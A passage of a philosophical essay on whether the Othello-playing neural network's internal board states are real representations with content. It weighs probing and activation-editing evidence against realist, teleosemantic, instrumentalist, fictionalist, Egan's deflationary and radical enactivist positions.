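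The location of the vehicle matters because behaviour alone doesn't determine what would happen if the system's internal states changed. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is driving home along a familiar route when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She gets there, although she has never driven to the school from where she is. She may have used a mental map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or always turned right out of habit in a town where that happens to work. We can't tell which from her arrival alone, but we could test whether she used the map by changing it, because she would go astray only if she were using it.

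An imaginary lookup table could give the Othello network's output for every possible list of moves. From the intentional stance, the table and the network are the same player. But if the table stores each answer separately, no single place in it can be edited to change the owner of E6 and leave the rest of the position alone. The realist's description distinguishes the two systems and predicts how each would respond to an edit, which a description of their play can't do.

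In another footnote, Dennett imagines two people who agree exactly about what a device will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines. They also disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes. Dennett says that there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is. A realist would open the device and change its parts. If the outputs followed one program's variables and ignored the other's, the question would have an answer after all. (This requires some limit on how freely one may match parts to variables.)

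Dennett could accept all these results, because the effects of the edits are more data in which the board is a real pattern. The realist has shown that a description of the network's play leaves something out, and has located the part of the network responsible. But the argument so far concerns only what that part does, and a realist about representation also claims that the part represents the board.

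### Being true or false of a board

Suppose someone edits the network so that E6 is decoded as "mine" when the disc there is the opponent's. A realist would say that the network now misrepresents E6. More cautiously, we could say that it is in a state that usually occurs with a different board. The edit shows that this state affects the network's moves, but many things affect what a machine does without being true or false. A spark plug, for example, helps a car run but isn't about anything.

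Millière and Buckner (2026) make the same distinction in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Probes and interventions can show that a state carries information and that the system uses it, but not that the state can be correct or incorrect. Their example is a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If a state's content is whatever causes it, the frog's state means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. We can call its response to a bee a mistake only if we have a reason to say that the state is supposed to respond to flies.

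Yetman deliberately leaves the capacity for error out of his conditions. He argues that full accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, since a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly, and a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost. This is a good reason not to define representation by success, but it doesn't explain what makes a map accurate, and Yetman says he offers no account of what determines content in a language model. His conditions therefore support the claim that the board states are inner causes more firmly than the claim that they have content.

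Millière and Buckner think that experiments can identify misrepresentation once there is a standard of correctness. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads the subject as plural, researchers change the activation so that the probe reads "singular", and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then writes the right verb, that is some evidence that a false inner state caused the error. Researchers could test an illegal Othello move in the same way, by checking how the probe reads the relevant discs and correcting the activation wherever the reading doesn't match the board. But the standard of correctness has to come from outside the test.

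### Functions fixed by training

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks what determines the content of a representation when that content doesn't come from an outside interpreter, which he calls the content question. On his account, a system has the function of performing a task if it reliably produces some outcome across a range of conditions, and if a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised that behaviour because of its results. The system performs the task by exploiting a relation between its inner states and the world. This may be a correlation, like the one between smoke and fire, or a correspondence in structure, like the one between a map and a city. The content of a state comes from the relation that explains how the system performs its task.

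In the Othello network, the outcome is a legal move, which the network produces across a huge variety of games. Training stabilised this outcome by adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty that is lower for legal predictions. The network exploits the correlation between a direction in its activations and the owner of the disc on E6. Activation along that direction would then mean "E6 is mine", and would be false whenever E6 isn't. Millière and Buckner emphasise structure instead, and regard the network as a model case of a system that exploits a correspondence between its inner states and a board.

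Shea argues that such contents help explain behaviour. A causal description may show how neural activity leads to behaviour, but he thinks we also need to know what the activity is about to understand why it leads to behaviour that suits the surroundings. Frances Egan objected that contents explain nothing on his account and that the account depends on an unacknowledged pragmatic element. Shea has since published a reply.

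Teleosemantic theories base content on function, and their original model was natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection. Mutations are random, while each training step changes the weights in a direction that should lower the penalty. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes provide a standard for what counts as working properly.

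If content depends on history, however, experiments on the finished network are not enough to establish it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the philosophers' case of Swampman, a being physically identical to an ordinary person but without the person's history. The equivalent for Othello would be someone drawing weights at random and happening to get exactly those of the trained network. Every probe and edit would give the same results on both networks, yet on a strictly historical theory, the random one would represent nothing. Shea accepts a similar conclusion about Swampman, who would have no settled contents when he first appeared. A realist who finds this unbelievable needs a theory of content that relies less on history.

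Another objection is that training rewards good prediction, and penalises errors about the board only when they make predictions worse. Suppose ten moves are legal and equally likely. A network that gives each a probability of 0.1 has an average penalty of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If a mistake about one disc leads it to treat an eleventh move as equally likely, the penalty rises to log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If the mistake instead leads it to give one of the legal moves a probability of only 0.001 and divide the rest equally among the other nine, the penalty rises to about 3.85 bits. A mistake about a disc that does not affect which moves are legal adds no penalty at that point in the game.

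Millière and Buckner take this objection seriously for language models, doubting that next-token prediction alone could give inner states the function of carrying information about the world outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière have suggested that later training on human preferences might do so, because people reward accurate answers. The Othello network had no such training. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes another of their suggestions, that a model may infer the standards of correctness for a narrow domain from its training. The example is GPT-4, which can play tic-tac-toe without being explicitly taught the rules. A network trained only on Othello seems an even better candidate.

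Goldstein and Levinstein reply more generally that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Natural selection, for example, favours accuracy about prey only insofar as it helps toads leave more offspring. But toads with cells that respond to small, dark, moving things caught more flies, so many philosophers say those cells have the function of detecting such things. A state gets its function from how it helped to earn the reward, even if the reward was for something else. By this reasoning, the Othello states have the function of tracking discs if tracking discs is how the network came to predict legal moves. A disc that doesn't affect the current move can also matter later in the game. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on the output of simple random processes and found that their activations contained information about possible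 futures beyond what the next prediction needed.

This reply answers the objection about reward, but the toad also illustrates a second difficulty. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things near a pond are flies, the toad's history doesn't settle whether its cells detect flies or anything small, dark and moving. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate in this way. For the Othello network, "the disc on E6 is mine" is true exactly when "replaying the moves so far gives E6 to the player whose turn it is" is true. No training game could favour one content over the other, so training can't determine whether the state is about a board or the list of moves.

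The realist can accept this. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello are like a grammar, which allows some sequences of moves and excludes others. Who owns a disc would then be a property of the sequence, much as being singular is a property of a subject noun, and Millière and Buckner think that training on prediction selects for states that track grammatical properties. The network's state could still be right or wrong about the position that the moves determine, though it wouldn't be about physical pieces, which the synthetic games never had.

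*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has within a system already organised to use contents, but not how a system first becomes organised that way. The Othello network began with random weights and no such organisation. The interventions show that its later layers now use the board states systematically. Whether they use them as representations is the point in dispute, so a realist account of the training can't assume that they do.

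The case for content is weaker for the places and dates in Llama-2. A list of Othello moves determines the board, but a body of text can be wrong about where a town is. If most of the training text put a town in the wrong county, a network whose inner map repeated the error would often predict that text better than one with a correct map, so training would favour states that track where the text places the town over states that track where it is. The causal part of the argument is also weaker, because Gurnee and Tegmark didn't move a city on the decoded map to see whether the model's statements about it changed.

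## The instrumentalist reading: board states as a tool of the analyst

One can describe everything the Othello network does without mentioning Othello. The description consists of the weights and the order in which the network multiplies, adds and compares numbers. Anyone with this description could calculate the 60 output probabilities exactly from a list of moves. They could do the same after editing an activation, since the later layers apply the same arithmetic to any list of 512 numbers.

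An instrumentalist concludes that talk of the board is a tool for the analyst. It is valuable because the analyst can predict the effect of any edit from the network's arithmetic, but can't tell from the arithmetic which edit to try. Someone working from the arithmetic alone would have to search a 512-dimensional space at every layer to make the network treat E6 as the current player's. A researcher who thinks in terms of discs can use a probe to find the vector to add, then calculate its effect.

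Many people similarly argue that language models "just" predict the next token or multiply matrices, so psychological descriptions of them are redundant. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) considers such arguments often too quick. It draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A complete description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false. For example, a pocket calculator adds numbers even though a full account of its circuits doesn't mention addition.

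The instrumentalist needs a reason to treat "the network represents E6 as black" differently from "the calculator adds". The usual reason is that experiments don't supply a standard by which the network's state would be true or false.

### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose it is White's turn and a researcher says of E6, "the network represents that this square is black". *Defending Representation Realism* (2021) points out that some deflationists about representation deny that representational theories depend on real inner states that play a representational role, while others deny that such states have objective content. Four views of the researcher's sentence differ mainly in which of these claims they deny, and how firmly.

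According to instrumentalism about patterns, it is literally true only that the network performs certain arithmetic and that people who attribute a board state to it predict its moves well. The board state is a convenient way for someone who knows Othello to organise the numbers. McAllister argues that scientists can divide any data into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways, which supports this view because it suggests that the analyst's purposes pick out the pattern. The view would be hard to defend if the division into squares made a difference inside the network regardless of anyone's purposes. The interventions are already evidence that it does, because the later layers respond to a change along one square's direction as they would to a change in that square.

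**Fictionalism** treats the sentence as part of a useful story. A researcher accepts it without believing it, much as a reader accepts that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. On this view, the literal truths are about activations and how they vary with the board, and the claim that the activations represent the board is make-believe. Mark Sprevak set out this view for neuroscience in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), though he didn't endorse it. It would let researchers keep talking usefully about representations without having to explain how a physical state gets its content.

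Sprevak raises two objections. The first is that fictionalism still faces the problem of content, and the Othello network shows how this might happen. In the researchers' story, a certain activation on White's turn means that E6 is black, and anyone who took it to mean "white" would get the story wrong. So the story needs a rule linking activations to colours, and finding such a rule was the original problem. The fictionalist can reply that the storytellers are free to make up the rule, but not every rule would help them predict the network's moves.

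His other objection is that fictional representations can't explain anything. An explanation of the network's behaviour that worked only if the state really represented the disc would count against fictionalism.

Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, defends a broader fictionalism that treats the human mind, understood as an inner world of representations, as a useful fiction. His critics object that the view undermines itself, because imagination and make-believe are mental states too. A fictionalist about networks alone avoids this difficulty, since people do the imagining. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects to the comparable view that chatbots' mental states are mere roleplay, on the grounds that roleplay normally requires someone to play the role. That objection doesn't apply here either, because the researchers tell the story about the discs and the network doesn't have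 to play a character in it.

**Egan's deflationary view** accepts the inner state as real but treats its content as a convenience. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan, 2018) uses the example of a machine that adds. One mapping, the realisation function, sorts the machine's physical states into types and ignores differences that don't matter to its operation. A second mapping, the interpretation function, assigns a number to each type. The machine adds if the states assigned to *n* and *m* cause it to enter the state assigned to *n* + *m*. For the Othello network, the realisation function would group activations by how far they extend along the E6 direction, and the interpretation function would assign a content such as "E6 is yours". Egan thinks such groups are as real as genes, which biologists also identify by what they do, ignoring some of their chemistry.

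Frances Egan's "theory proper" of a system includes the mathematical function it computes, the procedure and structures it uses, and the reliable correlations between its inner states and its surroundings. She holds that this is enough to explain why the system succeeds or fails. She assigns content to an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the theory to the ability people wanted to explain.

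A gloss still needs evidence, since a theorist can't interpret a system's states as share prices unless they track the market. But several glosses may fit the same evidence, and then the choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain. A biologist studying how a frog lives in its environment may say that the frog's neural state represents a fly, while one studying the frog's visual system may prefer to say that it represents a small dark moving thing.

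For Egan, whether the E6 state is about a disc or about the result of replaying the moves also depends on what the theorist is trying to explain. Someone explaining the network's play might choose the disc, and someone explaining how its early layers process the list of moves might choose the replay. A state that occurs in the wrong circumstances counts as a misrepresentation only relative to that choice. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan adds that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

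Egan denies that she is a fictionalist, since fictional objects can't cause anything and the states she calls representations can. Orlandi's *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026) likewise presents Egan's view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan would say that researchers who describe the Othello network in this way posit representations. On her account, researchers posit representations in a neural network if they model patterns of activation as causes and a gloss assigns contents to those patterns.

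Egan's view would be wrong if explaining some success required mentioning content. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues against her that content is a genuine explanatory posit in some parts of neuroscience. Other critics doubt that she can separate the theory from the gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of her position "uneasy bedfellows", and Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that computation and content may be more closely connected than she allows. A reader of her summary objected that a theorist can't pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting what the system does. Egan replied that theorists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but needn't use it in the explanation.

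Othello makes it especially hard to separate Egan's theory proper from the gloss. The synthetic games had no physical board. A position in them is just 64 variables, each with three possible values, and a rule updates them after each move. All of this is mathematics, so it could go into the theory proper, and only the words "disc", "black" and "player" would be left for the gloss. The two are easier to separate for Llama-2, because a pair of numbers in its activations is different from the location of a real city.

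**Deflationary realism**, the view of the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, treats the researcher's sentence as approximately true. People understand representation best from public examples such as maps and sentences, and scientists use these as an idealised model of what happens inside a cognitive system. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, which cites Coelho Mollo's work, argues that such a model fits imperfectly but captures central features of cognition to a good approximation.

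On this reading, the network does have a separable state for E6, and later layers use it somewhat as a person uses a mark on a map. The comparison is only a convenience where it implies details that maps have and the network lacks. For example, an activation can extend any distance along a direction, unlike a map symbol, which is either present or absent. Even calling the disc "black" is an idealisation, because on White's turn the network linearly encodes it as "yours". The reading would fail if the mismatches affected the central features too, for instance if the E6 state turned out to be a by-product of rules of thumb that never used it.

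Introducing his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Michael Kirchhoff makes a bolder claim about idealisation. He compares models of the mind to models of a gas whose molecules have no mass or size. He argues that the idealised terms in these models correspond to nothing in reality, but that scientists who use them can still aim at approximately true descriptions.

### Why edits work if the board is only a convenience

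When researchers use a description of the board to guide their edits to the network, its moves usually change to fit the altered board. A realist can argue that this would be a remarkable coincidence if the board existed only in the researchers' description.

Thomson and Piccinini make a similar argument about brains in *Neural Representations Observed* (2018). They argue that neural representations are as real as neurons, and not merely theoretical posits, because experimenters routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. This resembles entity realism in the philosophy of science, the view that we should believe in electrons because physicists can use them to affect other things. Drayson (2025) takes the opposite side in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*.

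In the Othello case, what researchers observe and manipulate is the vehicle, so this argument leaves the question of content open.

Egan can explain the success of the edits in these terms. An edit changes a vehicle, and the vehicle affects the moves. Content isn't one of the causes, but people choose a gloss partly because it makes a state's causal role easy to see, so a good gloss will lead them to effective edits. Chirimuuta (2024), in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, offers a related account of neuroscience, in which the brain is so complex that scientists have to simplify it drastically, and they use talk of representation to pick out the causal dependencies relevant to their purposes.

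This is a good answer to the realist about content. But it works only if there are causal dependencies to pick out, and in the Othello network these correspond to the board square by square. Someone who thinks the pattern itself is only a convenience can't give this answer without changing their view.

Another answer replaces truth with indication, the relation smoke has to fire. UC Irvine's *Deflationist Cognitive Science* (2024), the abstract of a talk by Sanchez Gomez, describes a strategy for doing this throughout computational explanations. A realist might say that the network chose a legal move because it correctly represented E6 as the opponent's. A deflationist would say that the network was in a state that normally occurs when E6 is the opponent's, and that this state leads to moves that are legal in that case. If the second explanation is as good as the first, the success of the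 first does not support realism about content.

For ordinary positions, the second explanation seems equally good. It is less convincing for boards that no legal game can reach, because the network's state never indicates such a board in normal circumstances. The deflationist can say that each direction still indicates its own square and that the later layers combine the directions. This explains the edits, but it assumes that the layers combine 64 indicators in roughly the way the rules of Othello combine 64 squares. Shea would regard that correspondence as a possible basis for content. The deflationist has therefore accepted most of the realist's account of the mechanism and disagrees only about whether the mechanism's states can be true or false.

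An instrumentalist might also say that researchers keep the labels that work. They dropped "black" and "white" in favour of "mine" and "yours", for example, so we should expect the surviving labels to be useful.

This explains why researchers chose one label over another, but not why the label also works in positions they didn't use to fit the probe, or why there was a simple label to find.

Finally, the instrumentalist can point out that false theories often work. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false but works for engineers because it is nearly right at the speeds they deal with. If talk of board states works for a similar reason, it is approximately true, as the deflationary realist claims.

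The success of the edits is therefore strong evidence against instrumentalism about the pattern but very little evidence against Egan's view. Whether it counts against fictionalism depends on what the fictionalist treats as make-believe. A fictionalist who accepts that the inner states are real, and treats only their status as representations as make-believe, can explain the edits as Egan does. One who treats the states themselves as make-believe has no explanation, which is Sprevak's second objection.

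### Whether the label is the right one

Even if an inner state is real, researchers may describe it wrongly. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that findings about a language model's internals are too fragile to show that it has beliefs, desires or intentions unless researchers also study its behaviour in many settings. They object to a method that lists criteria for a mental state, such as belief, and looks for an internal representation that meets them, though they aren't instrumentalists about representation. One list for belief requires that the representations be mostly accurate, fit together, work across different subjects and help produce the output.

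Friedman and Duede object that acceptance can have the same marks as belief. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. We can tell the difference by seeing whether she still relies on the assumption when the context or the stakes change, but a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't. The probe may not even be tracking truth, since the labels for "true" and "widely believed by experts" would be nearly the same. Friedman and Duede cite a truth probe trained on affirmative sentences that failed on negated ones. Later researchers found two directions, one that tracked truth in general and one that also depended on whether the sentence was affirmative or negative.

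They also use the Othello studies as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network, since the results depended so much on the labels. An instrumentalist could welcome this point, but the example partly supports the other side. Had researchers merely been projecting, colour, the concept they started with, should have worked as well as "mine" and "yours". (Friedman and Duede also describe the Othello results as early evidence of a "truth direction", but the probes decoded the contents of squares, not the truth of statements.)

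Friedman and Duede propose to start from behaviour and vary its setting. For a language model, researchers could change its training or standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. The proposal draws on a 2017 argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They did not realise that prey produce much more local signals until they watched the fish catch prey. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

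The Othello edits already meet part of this demand, because researchers judge them by the network's moves. But the network only chooses next moves, so researchers have no other behaviour they can use to test whether "E6 is yours" is a better label than another description that fits the same moves.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* distinguishes two uses of the word "representation". Engineers use it for any internal encoding that helps them describe, compare or manipulate a model, and the paper accepts this use without requiring a theory of content. This is close to instrumentalism, but only about the engineers' usage. For stronger claims, the paper argues that researchers should identify the vehicle, explain how it contributes to success and failure, and show its causal role. An instrumentalist wouldn't require all this, because usefulness would be enough.

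A 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues mainly challenges the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's group had found that larger and better models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways, and suggested that the models were converging on the structure of a single reality. Gröger's group showed that chance correlations between activations and other properties also become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained. This calls for caution about evidence from similarity alone, such as Yuan and Søgaard's comparison of Othello models. It matters less for evidence from editing a network's activations, since a chance correlation would rarely let researchers control the network's moves.

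Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, asks what a whole language model represents, in the sense that a scientific model represents its target. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers construct, and not the structure of language or, directly, the world. He also holds that someone talking to a chatbot is engaging in a fiction. This resembles Sprevak's fictionalism but concerns the model as a whole rather than its internal states. By Ruyant's reasoning, the Othello network as a whole might represent a class of legal games, and one could accept this while holding any of the four views about its state for E6.

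### A pattern one can miss

Dennett and Egan both think that people's purposes help decide which interpretation to use, and neither thinks there has to be a deeper fact that makes one interpretation the true one. Unlike the instrumentalist, though, Dennett thinks that a person who knows only the arithmetic is missing a real pattern, not just a shortcut.

Suppose this person calculates the network's outputs for two lists of moves that lead to the same position by different routes, with the same player to move. The most likely next moves come from the same small set both times. Someone who looked only at the two calculations would get each result exactly but have no reason to expect them to agree, while anyone who thought of the board could have predicted the agreement. The results would agree even if nobody had ever invented Othello or noticed that the two lists were related. This is the sense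 in which Dennett thinks a pattern can exist even if everyone misses it.

Dennett also differs from Egan, whose account requires a real inner state to interpret. If researchers had found no inner state encoding the board, Egan would have to say that the network has no representation of E6, but Dennett could still point to the pattern in its play.

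## What a radical enactivist can accept

Radical enactivists are the philosophers most likely to accept everything researchers have found inside the Othello network and still deny that its internal states are true or false of a board. Enactivists understand cognition as a living creature interacting with its surroundings, and they put less weight on inner models. Many still allow some inner representation, for instance of the actions that suit a situation, but Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin allow none in basic cognition. They set out this position in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and developed it in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), where they argue that contentful thought arises only with shared social practices, above all language. They were writing about animals and people, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a network.

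### Why covariation is not content

Hutto and Myin hold that a state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. Their Hard Problem of Content is to explain, using only what the natural sciences recognise, how a physical state could come to have truth or accuracy conditions.

Many philosophers have tried to explain representational content by starting from covariation. But the correlation between the Othello network's activations and which player holds square E6 provides no standard of correctness, so exceptions show only that the correlation is imperfect, not that the network has misrepresented the board.

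The measure of information that Yetman uses has the same limitation, because it is symmetrical:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *I*(*Y*, *X*)

If the activation carries information about square E6, then E6 carries just as much about the activation, yet nobody thinks that a disc represents the inside of a network. A one-to-one correspondence between squares and directions in activation space isn't enough for representation on its own either, because it is also symmetric.

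Roberts (2013), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, describes the dilemma that Hutto and Myin draw from this. If information is only covariation, it isn't content. If it is something more, content is an extra, irreducible property of some physical systems, and nobody has explained it.

Realists usually add a function next, fixed by natural selection or, for a network, by training. Hutto and Myin think this is the best theory available, but they want to drop its claims about meaning. Selection can explain why a frog's tongue goes for flies, and it gives that response a target and a standard for success or failure. But catching a fly is not the same as getting something right about flies, and we can explain the catch without supposing that the frog describes its target in any way. Hutto and Myin call this directedness without content "Ur-intentionality".

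On this view, a state that helped the Othello network reduce its training penalty has served its function, but that doesn't make it true. Hutto and Myin think that truth requires a further kind of norm, found in language users who, in Huw Price's words, "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". A spectator who says that E6 is black has to withdraw the claim if someone points to a white disc there. Training changes a network's weights when its predictions are poor, but the network has made no commitment to be correct about the board.

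### The decoded board without content

An enactivist can therefore grant that the activations covary with the board, that their geometry matches it square by square, and that they affect the network's moves. Hutto and Myin similarly describe brain activity as maintaining connections with features of the world and influencing what an organism does, without representing those features.

Hutto and Myin borrow a comparison from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who likens a single neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room. The man follows rules for exchanging Chinese symbols without knowing what any of them mean. A neuron likewise just responds to its neighbours, even if its activity correlates well with something far away. Cao thinks whole organisms do use meaningful signals, but Hutto and Myin extend her conclusion about single neurons to all neural activity. It could easily be extended again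 to the layers of a neural network, which receive lists of numbers and compute further lists.

Hutto and Myin also warn against treating information as a substance, citing Christopher Timpson's point that sending information isn't like transporting potatoes or piping water. An enactivist would restate the claim that the Othello network stores the board in its middle layers and passes it on to the later ones as a claim about which activations covary with the board and which later computations depend on them.

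The same approach applies to a result that looks like self-correction. When researchers flip a disc at only one layer, a later layer can restore it. The earlier, unedited activations still influence that layer, which explains the restoration without assuming that the network noticed a mistake.

In an online discussion with Hutto and Myin, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson objected that they were rejecting a harmless and useful notion of representation. He argued that a map of New York represents the city because people navigate by it and it can be more or less accurate, and that the same should hold for an inner map. His example was a young songbird that hears an adult's song, stays silent for months and then gradually learns to match it. On his account, the bird compares its own song with a stored representation of the adult's.

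Myin replied that the bird's brain has changed in a way that corresponds to the song, and that this correspondence explains the learning. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk. The Othello network seems a clear case of specificity, since editing the E6 direction affects the moves that depend on E6. Thomson and Myin would disagree about whether the direction also specifies something about the square. An enactivist could add that a street map belongs to a public practice in which people make, consult and criticize maps, while no such practice surrounds an activation.

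Thomson answered that systematic covariation *is* information, and that by a representation he means only information with a function, so the dispute looks partly verbal. *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, a critical response to the first book, makes the related complaint that Hutto and Myin merely reinterpret the representations of cognitive science as meaningless signs, much as Stephen Stich proposed in the 1980s.

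Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, has a more specific objection to the programme, which Hutto had by then extended with Glenda Satne. He argues that Hutto and Satne leave no room for a kind of content that matters to cognitive science and needn't involve beliefs or desires. The E6 state is a good candidate for such content, since someone can call the state a representation without claiming that the network believes anything. The enactivist has to answer that nothing the network does has to be explained by this content. That claim is easiest to judge by looking at how an enactivist might understand the researchers' talk of boards.

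### Board talk as a useful fiction

Anti-representationalists have already faced this kind of problem with predictive processing, the theory of the brain that Gładziejewski relies on. Its terms seem to refer to states with content. A prediction, for example, seems to be a claim that can turn out false. One response is to replace such terms with causal ones wherever possible and treat the rest as useful fictions.

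The first step relies on Ramsey's job description challenge. Ramsey argues that a state fails this challenge if its only job is to occur when something else occurs, and that such a state is better described as a relay. Nico Orlandi similarly treats the prior probabilities in these theories as biases that, like valves, skew the brain towards certain responses. An enactivist could say the same of the weights that make the Othello network treat central squares as occupied late in a game.

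A radical enactivist can replace much of the representational language used to describe the Othello network. For example, "the network represents E6 as mine" becomes "the activation extends far along this vector". The new description doesn't mention the board, but a researcher still has to refer to E6 to find the vector, because the labels for training the probe come from replaying games on a board.

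Successful edits are compatible with the fiction as long as only the content is fictional. The vector and the effect of adding it to an activation are both real, so it is no mystery that the story can lead researchers to the right vector. Sprevak objects that the story needs a rule linking activations to colours. Enactivists already accept that human practices involve content, so they can answer that the rule can belong to the researchers' practice of labelling. In that practice, a colleague with the transcript can point out that someone has labelled a square wrongly.

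Fictionalism is in some tension with Hutto's own work, however. In *Fictionalism about folk psychology* (Hutto, 2013), he argues that people who want to defend everyday talk of beliefs and desires should show that the threats to it are unjustified, rather than retreat to calling it fiction. An enactivist who follows him would have to be a fictionalist about networks only. That is consistent, because reading a board from activations is a recent laboratory technique, and giving up the literal truth of such readings would be a much smaller loss than giving up the literal truth of what people say about one another.

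### Board talk as the scientist's model

Instead of calling the board a fiction, an enactivist could say that it belongs to the researchers' model *of* the network and deny that the network has a model of its own. Philosophers have drawn this distinction in a dispute about the free energy principle, a mathematical framework on which any system that keeps itself in existence must minimise a quantity called free energy. The quantity *F* can't be smaller than the surprise of the system's sensory input:

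*F* ≥ −log *p*(input)

Here *p* is the probability of the input under a model. A next-token network's training loss is also a surprise in this sense, but engineers can compute it exactly, so they don't need a bound. In both cases one can ask whose model gives the probability.

van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, distinguishes the models that scientists use to understand living systems from any models that organisms themselves use to get around. He recommends an instrumentalist view of the models in the free energy framework. Hutto and Myin cite a similar point from Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who argue that theorists mistake the abstractness of their computational models for a feature of the processes being modelled.

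In the Othello case, the researchers' model consists of 64 squares, each with three possible values, and a probe that links the squares to activations. The model describes the network well, but that doesn't show that the network uses anything like it. An equation can describe a planet's orbit even though the planet doesn't solve the equation.

Successful edits challenge this position more than good descriptions do. An edit changes one of the states that the researchers' model picks out, and the network's later computations respond. So the network's processing runs through states that correspond to the model's variables, whereas a planet only fits a model of its motion from outside. An enactivist can accept this and say that depending on a state is different from consulting a model. But they are then instrumentalist only about calling those states a model *for the network*. They have to be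 realist about the states and how they depend on one another, which is enough for a world model by the weak definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use.

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, object to a common route to instrumentalism. They attribute this argument to its defenders:

1. Scientific models distort their targets by idealising and approximating.
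2. Realism requires models to be literally true of their targets.
3. So the models aren't true and accurate, and realism about them is false.

They reject the second step. A realist can hold that a model is approximately or partly true, or that science is working towards accuracy in the long run. They use the term "literalist fallacy" for inferring instrumentalism merely because a model doesn't fit its target literally, and they accuse van Es and his co-author Inês Hipólito of committing it in another paper. Galileo's models mixed real things, such as projectiles, with fictional ones, such as frictionless planes, and the fictional parts didn't make the models false of projectiles.

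In talk of boards, too, the three-valued square is an idealisation, but the vector and its effects on later layers are not. An instrumentalist who dismissed the board because activations aren't exactly three-valued, or because probes misread a few squares, would commit the literalist fallacy.

Hutto and Myin's argument doesn't depend on that kind of mismatch. They would still deny that the network's states had content even if a probe read every square correctly in every game and every edit worked perfectly, because even a perfect correspondence doesn't supply a standard of truth. Kirchhoff and his co-authors give the enactivist a good reason to be a realist about the mechanism, but their defence of approximate truth concerns the scientists' model and doesn't show that anything in the network is true or false.

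### Dennett's mild realism

Dennett's position is the hardest of these for an enactivist to accept, although it looks attractive at first. He doesn't require beliefs to match sentences in the head, and he is willing to find patterns in what a system does.

Dennett has no test for content separate from his test for patterns. On his view, to have beliefs is just to behave in a pattern that one can predict by ascribing beliefs. He rejects the distinction between systems that literally have intentional states and systems we only describe as if they did, and he extends the intentional stance as far down as thermostats. So if we can predict the network's moves well by saying "the network takes E6 to be its own", that statement is about as true as any ascription of belief can be. An enactivist who accepts the pattern on Dennett's terms therefore seems to have accepted the content too.

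The enactivist can reply that a pattern may be real without being a pattern of contents. Take any description of the network that uses the phrase "represents that", and replace the phrase throughout with "is in the state that normally accompanies the fact that". The new description makes the same predictions about moves and edits. If *L* is the length of a description in bits, then

*L*(without content) ≤ *L*(with content) + *c*

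where *c* is the cost of stating the replacement rule once. If the rule takes 500 bits, it adds 0.0005 bits per game over a million games. Anyone betting on the network's moves would make the same bets with either description. Dennett's test therefore shows that there is a pattern but gives no reason to prefer the description that mentions content.

Dennett could accept the arithmetic and draw the opposite conclusion. He might say that if the two descriptions never lead to different bets, there is no further fact about which one is right, and the enactivist is merely avoiding a word. To resist this, the enactivist has to insist that there is a further fact, namely whether the network's states are subject to a norm of truth. This position is coherent, but it accepts Dennett's account of when a pattern exists while rejecting his account of what it takes to have content.

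In a 2013 article, Hutto classes Dennett as a fictionalist in a broad sense, because Dennett thinks everyday psychology picks out objective patterns whose contents are indeterminate, so that beliefs are at best mildly real. If that reading is right, mild realism about the Othello network amounts to a real pattern plus a fiction about its content, which an enactivist can accept with few concessions. Dennett would probably reject the fictionalist label, since he insists that such patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Hutto thinks even mild realism is too weak for human beliefs, so he is more of a realist than Dennett about people and less of one about simpler systems.

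In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) propose keeping part of Dennett's theory while giving up the assumption that all intentionality has content. They use selection and learning to explain basic directedness, which lacks content, and something like Dennett's stance to explain contentful beliefs and desires. An account of social practices connects the two.

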